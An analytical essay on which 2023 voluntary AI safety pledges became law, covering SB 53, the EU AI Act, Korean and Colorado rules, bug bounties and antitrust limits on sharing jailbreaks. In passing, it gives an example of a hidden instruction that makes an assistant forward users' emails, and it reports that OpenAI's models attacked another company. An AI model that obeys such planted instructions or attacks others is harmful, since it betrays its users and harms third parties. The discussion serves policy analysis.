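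The G7 had no power to make its code binding, so binding rules depended on national legislatures. Political stability does not explain the different results in Canada and South Korea. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI act twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law, and Canada's bill died eleven days after the act passed.

Cross-party support seems to have mattered more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* recounts that South Korean legislators had been working on comprehensive AI bills since 2021. They merged 19 of these bills into one text that both main parties backed. Canada's government had no majority and had tied its AI rules to a contested privacy reform.

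The Korean act was also much easier for industry to accept, which is probably part of why it passed. It combines its duties with subsidies and other support for AI companies, and its safety rules apply to very few models. Its fines are small for a large developer, whereas Canada's bill would have allowed fines set as a share of a company's worldwide revenue.

Stricter rules do not look imminent. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee adopted principles for future legislation. Ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' current duties instead of adding to them. They may still legislate quickly if misuse of AI endangers people in ways existing law cannot address (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, ZDNet Korea, 2026). The ministry cannot start fining companies before 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend the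 grace period.

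## Pledges that never became legal duties

Five promises from 2023 have no clear counterpart in the American, European or South Korean laws on advanced AI. They concern bug bounties, information sharing between companies, research on societal risks, work on society's greatest challenges, and testing general models for bias. A related binding rule partly covers most of them.

| Promise | Nearest binding rule | What the rule leaves out |
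|---|---|---|
| Bounties for outside reports (pledge 4) | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Rewards, and flaws unrelated to cybersecurity |
| Sharing between companies (pledge 2) | Incident reports to governments | Any exchange between developers |
| Research on societal risks (pledge 7) | Risk assessment under the EU AI Act | Research as such |
| Society's greatest challenges (pledge 8) | None for companies | Everything |
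| Bias testing (pledges 1 and 6) | Discrimination rules for AI used in decisions | Tests of the general model itself |

### Bug bounties

Pledge 4 would have been easy to enact, because a court could tell whether a company had a bounty programme. The White House text listed "unsafe behaviors" as an example of what outsiders should report.

California's SB 53 lets the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents to the state. But it offers no reward, and discovering a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards usually wouldn't count as such an incident.

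The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer. It sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which can include standalone software, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. This duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These include having a policy for handling vulnerabilities that outsiders disclose and a contact address for reporting them. A bounty is one way to encourage such reports, but the regulation doesn't require one.

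Whether these rules apply to an AI model depends on how the company supplies it. An assistant app that people install on their phones is probably a covered product, and the model on the company's servers may count as part of that product if the app cannot work without it. A model that customers use only through a website is more likely to be a service outside the regulation.

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers only weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. That would probably include a hidden instruction that makes an assistant forward its user's emails to a stranger. It would not include a tendency to give worse medical advice to women, although pledge 4 could cover that as an unsafe behaviour. The Act will therefore give some outside researchers somewhere to send their findings, arguably the most useful part of a bounty programme, but it does not entitle them to payment.

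### Sharing with governments and sharing with competitors

Pledge 2 covered sharing information "among companies and governments". Only sharing with governments became law, through the incident reports that California, New York, Illinois, the EU and South Korea require. Developers don't have to warn each other under any of these laws.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that six of the sixteen signatories belong to, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes reporting as a one-way message to an authority after a defined event, and sharing as a continuing exchange, often about problems that have not hurt anyone yet.

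In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into models;
- "capabilities of concern", such as skills that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Recipients of information shared through the Frontier Model Forum may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, and outsiders cannot see the exchanges.

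If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that probably works on most leading chatbots, the agreement allows it to share the prompt with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX's AI division and smaller developers are not members, so their users might stay exposed. If Anthropic finds that models trained in a certain way give lower scores to job applications from women, the finding doesn't fit any of the three categories, although pledge 2 referred to "trust and safety risks" in general.

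### The competition-law worry

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but condemn some, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. Companies that agree to release fewer models, or to release them later, risk having their agreement condemned in the same way.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that antitrust risk deters even harmless contact, because in-house lawyers cannot tell researchers in advance what they may discuss. The Justice Department and the FTC added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that is already spreading.

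The best documented case concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so pooling the evidence would help identify a campaign. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

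The two agencies and Congress have removed this kind of doubt before. In 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress wrote that protection into a statute. The statute's long-term renewal has since been held up, according to ArcaMax, and it does not cover the newer risks from AI, according to Just Security.

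In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of conduct:

1. **Sharing.** Companies could exchange information or assistance about listed security risks, including weapons, loss of control over AI, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
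2. **Delay.** Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice.

A company facing an antitrust claim would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. The government could still obtain an injunction if the conduct was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The notices would be confidential, so the public might never learn that companies had agreed to slow down.

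Most of the opposition is to coordinated delay. The companies sought a broad antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), which comes from a different political direction, calls the request "a ruse".

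Antitrust specialists object less to guidance than to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of unnamed experts opposed a special statute, but many wanted the agencies to explain the existing rules. One pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. The Court rejected their argument that competition itself was dangerous.

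That case is a serious problem for an agreement to delay models, but a much smaller one for a shared list of jailbreaks, which neither raises prices nor keeps a product off the market. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The companies are probably more cautious than the law requires, which is understandable when a mistake could lead to years of litigation.

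The bill does not appear to have advanced since its introduction. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Either measure would only permit companies to share such information, so a developer that kept a dangerous jailbreak to itself would still break no law.

### Research and public benefit

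In Pledge 7, companies promised to prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois impose no research duty, nor do the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. Under Article 55 of the EU Act, a provider may have to study a risk to assess it, but it can stop once it has assessed its own model and need not share its findings with other researchers.

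The pledge's promise to protect children has more backing in law. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take extra precautions with minors. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also bind AI companies, but they predate the pledges. These laws require safeguards in particular products but let companies decide what research to do.

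Pledge 8 has even less legal backing. California's planned computing cluster and South Korea's support for AI companies are government responsibilities, and New York's fees on large developers fund supervision.

Legislators could have required AI developers to provide funding, for example through a levy that pays for independent research on discrimination or for cancer screening projects. American telephone companies must already contribute to a similar fund, which subsidises service in rural areas, schools and libraries.

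Voluntary spending is hard to compare with such a duty because companies do not report it in a common form. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in nearly three years. Equal shares would have been a little under $600,000 per year for each of its six members. The companies also fund their own research, and the Forum's money went to security, a small part of what pledge 7 covers.

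### Bias testing

South Korea's risk assessments come closest to requiring developers to test general-purpose models for bias, but they may not apply to any model yet. The EU's code for these models only suggests that developers consider bias as a further risk.

Discrimination laws mostly apply later, when someone uses AI to make a decision about a person. New York City, for example, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before they use an automated hiring tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the employer has to publish the ratio, 0.70, but the law doesn't set a passing score.

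Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. But a company that released a general chatbot without testing it for bias would not normally have broken the act unless the chatbot played a substantial part in decisions in those areas.

That duty never took effect. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the replacement dropped the risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care.

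Colorado's new law requires companies to tell people before using an automated tool for an important decision about them, and to explain the decision afterwards if it goes against them. Ogletree Deakins notes that the law covers job applicants and employees, and that a company cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto someone else. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

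Colorado replaced a duty to act with a duty to disclose. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to an employer that rejects women because of a biased tool, but applicants will usually have to discover the bias first.

### Why legislators left these promises out

Vague wording explains well why pledges 7 and 8 never became legal duties. A company that agrees to "support" research on climate change could comply with one small grant, and a court would have no way to decide whether it had done enough. But wording does not explain every outcome. The EU enacted a requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity even though the term is vague, and none of the laws requires bounties even though pledge 4 named a definite act.

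Cost explains little about why these pledges never became legal duties. Companies can set the size of their own bug bounties, and many already run bounty programmes for ordinary software. Cost mattered more in Colorado, where critics said that annual assessments and risk programmes would stifle innovation. Those duties would have applied to many small businesses, whereas a bias test for frontier models would apply mainly to very large companies.

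Competition law affects only sharing between companies. It explains why they share so little better than it explains why no statute requires them to share more, since a legislature that ordered developers to warn each other about serious flaws could exempt those warnings from antitrust law in the same statute.

First Amendment limits on compelled speech may have discouraged legislators from requiring reports on societal harms. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A state that made AI developers publish their views on fairness could face the same objection. But the ruling is a weaker reason not to require tests, especially if the results go to a regulator in confidence.

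Political change clearly hurt rules on bias. The Trump administration attacked Colorado's law by name and joined the lawsuit against it. But Colorado's Democratic governor had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, according to EPIC, a privacy group. California, New York and Illinois also left bias out of their frontier laws, although their Democratic governors were willing to defy the president on AI.

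A shift of attention to catastrophic risk fits the bias case better, and it began before Trump returned to office. Biden's executive order had already left bias out of its interim test subjects. California's vetoed SB 1047 focused on mass harm, as do the Forum's agreement and the Schiff-Banks bill. A draft federal bill from June 2026 concentrates on frontier developers and leaves most businesses that use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

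This shift left a gap in the rules on bias. Frontier laws apply to the companies that build general models but don't cover discrimination, while discrimination laws apply mainly to businesses that use AI for particular decisions. The developer of a general model can therefore have no duty to address bias under either kind of law.

None of these explanations accounts for why bounties never became a legal duty. The most likely reason is that legislators saw them as one of several ways to find flaws, and preferred to require either a result, such as adequate security, or a report when something went wrong.

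### Which promises should have become law?

The case for leaving pledge 8 voluntary is strong. Officials would have to decide which projects count as helping society, and companies would have an incentive to relabel products they already planned to sell. If a government wants more cancer research, it can tax companies and fund the research itself.

The Forum's argument about information sharing is more contestable. It says that companies will tell each other less if what they share can lead to penalties, and that a broad reporting duty would overwhelm officials with reports of trivial incidents. This is persuasive for early suspicions and near misses, but less so for a confirmed flaw that affects several companies' models, because the developer that found it may gain from a competitor's embarrassment. A narrow duty to warn the other companies of such flaws, with protection from liability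 for the warning, would not affect informal exchanges.

Bounties fall in between. A law requiring them would achieve little if companies could set the payment at $10. It would be more useful to require developers to accept reports about unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws, and to promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith. Half of the signatories scored zero on pledge 4, so the voluntary pledge has not achieved this everywhere.

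The loss of bias testing is the most serious. The companies promised in 2023 to pay attention to bias, but most of the places that have since regulated frontier models don't legally require them to. A general model has no single selection rate, and whether it treats people fairly depends on the task, so there is a reasonable case for testing at the point of use. But if 500 employers build hiring tools on the same model, each would have to find the same flaw separately, and none could retrain the model. The developer could test common uses, such as ranking job applications, once before release and fix the problem for all 500.

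## Whether the pledges shaped the laws

A law can resemble a pledge without being based on it, because legislators and companies were reading the same research and worrying about the same dangers. The 2023 pledges are closely related to Executive Order 14110, which came from the same White House. Their influence on California's SB 53 appears weak and mostly indirect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models cannot have come from the pledges, because the European Parliament was already proposing them before the pledges existed.

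### What would count as evidence

The case that the pledges shaped a law is strongest if the law came later, shares details with them that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently, and has no earlier source in common with them for those details. It also helps if the law's drafters say they used the pledges, especially if they had nothing to gain by saying so.

The pledges fairly clearly shaped the G7 code. It appeared 101 days after the first pledges and repeats their comparison between guarding model weights and guarding trade secrets, which two groups of drafters are unlikely to have come up with separately. A law that mentions biological weapons is weaker evidence of influence, because it shares only a topic with pledge 1. OpenAI had already identified such weapons as a potential threat in its March 2023 safety report on GPT-4. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding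 California Senate Bill 1047*, cites that report as evidence for his bill.

A pledge might influence a law by giving drafters their wording or politicians an argument, without affecting whether the law passes or how strict it is. Effects on passage and strictness matter most and are the hardest to demonstrate.

### Executive Order 14110

The three-month gap between the first pledges and the executive order is weak evidence that the pledges led to the order. On the day it announced the pledges, the White House said it was already developing an executive order, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The White House (2023) repeated this at the second signing in September.

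The wording is better evidence that the pledges shaped the order. Four of the five test subjects in pledge 1 reappear in the order, including self-replication, which few government documents had mentioned before. But the same administration produced both texts, so officials may have used the same list twice. When Biden signed the order, the White House described it as building on the work that had led to the pledges, which fits either explanation.

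The pledges may still have made the order easier to issue. A company that had publicly promised to red-team its models would have looked inconsistent if it objected to reporting the results. This is plausible, but confirming it would require testimony or records from the officials involved.

Alternatively, both documents may have had the same cause. The linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House might "feel stymied by the split Congress" and want to look like it was doing something. On that view, officials turned to pledges and then to an old defence statute because they could not get a new law.

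### The ancestors of SB 53

In a hearing transcript that CalMatters published, Wiener traced SB 53 to SB 1047, Newsom's veto and the working group's report. He did not mention the White House in that account.

SB 1047 grew out of an outline called SB 294, which Time reported on 13 September 2023. According to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a press release from his office, SB 294 would have required developers to submit plans explaining which risks they tested for, how they would respond to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add new capabilities. This is recognisably the frontier AI framework that SB 53 later required, and none of the eight pledges contains anything like it. The press release does not mention the pledges, although they were less than eight weeks old.

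The outline called this approach "responsible scaling", the term Anthropic used for the safety policy it published six days after Time's article. The bill therefore could not have copied the published policy. More likely, both drew on ideas then circulating among safety researchers. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group whose founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the outline.

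The pledges may have influenced California legislation indirectly, through Biden's order. Wiener said that SB 1047 drew heavily on the order, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The threshold of 10^26 operations supports his claim, because the number is fairly arbitrary and the order used it before either California bill did. The pledges themselves contain no compute threshold.

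### The California report

In September 2024, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to prepare *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They published it in June 2025, after receiving more than 60 responses to a draft. The report does not endorse any bill.

Its main argument is that developers know far more about the risks of their models than governments do, so the law should make them disclose more and let outsiders check it. Much of the support comes from history. Oil companies modelled global warming accurately while telling the public that it was uncertain, and tobacco companies did much the same with lung cancer. The paper disclaims any suggestion that AI companies have the same motives. It also cites a 2024 index of 14 AI developers, in which they averaged 31% for transparency about how they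 reduce risks.

SB 53's public reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections all follow recommendations in the working group's report. In the findings in AGORA's copy of the act, the legislature credits the group and its report but does not mention the White House pledges.

The report mentions the pledges in only one sentence, which says that the commitments obtained by the Biden administration and the G7 call for public transparency reports. For the security of model weights, which pledge 3 covers, it cites the G7 code and the Seoul commitments instead. It discusses companies' own safety frameworks more, and suggests they could lead to an industry consensus on risk thresholds.

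But SB 53 departs from the report in its thresholds, which rely on compute and revenue. The report advised against generic thresholds based on a company's size and against using training compute alone.

The report's influence is also hard to separate from that of SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) described the draft report's principles as surprisingly close to SB 1047, given that Li had lobbied against that bill. The same idea in SB 53 could have come from either the report or the vetoed bill.

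### "Codifying" the commitments

Sponsors of the state bills gave the pledges much more credit when campaigning for the bills. In August 2024 Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 1047 "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made, and a letter from Wiener that month named the commitments made to the White House and in Seoul. His office said the same of SB 53 a year later, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, as did Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

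These statements are weak evidence about drafting, because the sponsors had reason to make their bills sound modest. They are also only loosely accurate. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic capabilities that their tests revealed, while pledge 1 promised only the tests. The Seoul commitments match the bill more closely.

The statements do show that the pledges were useful in argument, because a company could hardly call a test unworkable after promising the president that it would run one. Senator Scott Wiener also used the pledges to argue that promises were inadequate. After the veto, his office quoted him as saying that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

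The pledges are more likely to have directly influenced California's 2024 watermarking law than SB 53. The watermarking law shares details with pledge 5, such as leaving out text and including an API for checking content, that are specific enough to suggest borrowing. However, the industry standard for provenance data is older than both the law and the pledge and could explain some of the resemblance.

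### The EU AI Act

The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, 37 days before the first pledges. The position would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test their models extensively and ensure appropriate cybersecurity. It also suggested involving independent experts in evaluations. The EU's testing and security duties therefore have an earlier source than pledges 1 and 3.

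The pledges could still have affected the details of the EU AI Act, because negotiators did not agree on the final text until December 2023. That text added a separate tier for models with systemic risk, a compute threshold and an explicit duty of adversarial testing, none of which were in Parliament's version. The compute threshold looks more like the one in Biden's order than anything in the pledges. Adversarial testing appears in pledge 1, but leading developers were already doing it.

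European legislation may also have shaped the pledges. The companies signed in July, knowing what the European Parliament had voted for in June. A developer that expected binding tests in Europe gave up little by promising the White House similar ones.

### Two theories of voluntary rules

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that governments often choose soft law, such as voluntary rules, because it is easier to negotiate and lets them learn before committing themselves. Soft law can be a step towards binding law, although they think it is sometimes the better final arrangement. They were writing about agreements between states, but their reasoning also applies to company pledges. Once several companies test their models in similar ways, a legislature can copy a working practice, and those companies have less to lose from a law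 that requires it.

Economists have a less flattering theory, in which companies volunteer to avoid regulation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Suppose a law would be worth 15 to campaigners and winning it would cost them 10, so they will campaign. If companies voluntarily provide 6 of the 15, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies have then avoided the law by doing less than half of what it would have required. The three economists also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as evidence that the threat of regulation matters.

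A weak law can have the same effect as a voluntary promise. The California report describes how tobacco companies lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous", and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The federal rule then displaced stronger state ones.

### What the signatories lobbied for

The signatories took different positions on SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would have required them to test for catastrophic risks. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for amendments that would limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

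Companies that opposed SB 1047 may still have meant to keep their pledges, because the bill also included audits, a shutdown requirement and potential liability, none of which they had promised. But Wiener wrote that a number of the companies fighting it also opposed some or all of about 30 other AI bills then before the legislature, which makes it harder to attribute their opposition to the particular faults of SB 1047.

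The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists only one frontier developer, Anthropic, in support of the bill. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three more opposed it unless amended, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The committee says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential instead of public and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

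OpenAI's proposals come closest to the economists' theory, because in both a voluntary arrangement would have replaced state duties. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership that would exempt participating companies from state rules on frontier models. That August it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

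Companies also disagreed about preemption. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. The Senate rejected a later compromise 99 to 1, according to MultiState. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state regulation and campaigned against Bores over the RAISE Act.

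Other evidence fits the delay theory less well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended licensing for advanced models in Senate testimony two months before the pledges, which would be strange if he only wanted to head off regulation. In 2026, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, although by then its own models had attacked another company.

Some people in the industry seem to share the political scientists' view. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that before President Trump called off the first signing of his order on voluntary model reviews, his former adviser David Sacks passed on fears that the reviews could "harden into a de facto licensing regime". After Trump signed a version in June, Senator Josh Hawley promptly called for compulsory reporting and monitoring, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order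 on AI Innovation and Security*.

The two theories are compatible, and SB 53 roughly fits both. Existing practice made the law easier to pass, and lobbying kept it close to that practice. But the practice California made compulsory, publishing safety frameworks, was not among the 2023 pledges.

Legislators do not seem to regard pledges and laws as alternatives. In 2026 the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked frontier developers to negotiate a new agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that the agreement would not replace government action.

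### The missing comparison

Measuring the pledges' effect on the laws would require a similar legislature regulating similar companies that had made no pledges. No such case exists, because the same few developers sell their models almost everywhere and their pledges were public. The EU comes closest because it started work on its law before the pledges, but it finished the law after them and differs from the United States in many other ways.

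The technology also changed while legislators were working. By April 2025, according to the California report, OpenAI was warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Legislators might have acted on such warnings even if no company had signed the 2023 commitments.

Bug bounties were among the pledges, but no jurisdiction wrote them into law. California's expert report recommended whistleblower protections, which became law even though they were not among the pledges. This suggests that a pledge to the White House did little to turn an idea into law unless someone else was also pushing for it. Eight pledges are too few to prove this, and bug bounties may have failed for other reasons.

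Better evidence may come from the drafting history of Biden's order. If officials added or strengthened the reporting duties after the companies had agreed to test their models, that would be a good sign that the pledges influenced the order. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting the Biden White House's records in January 2030.
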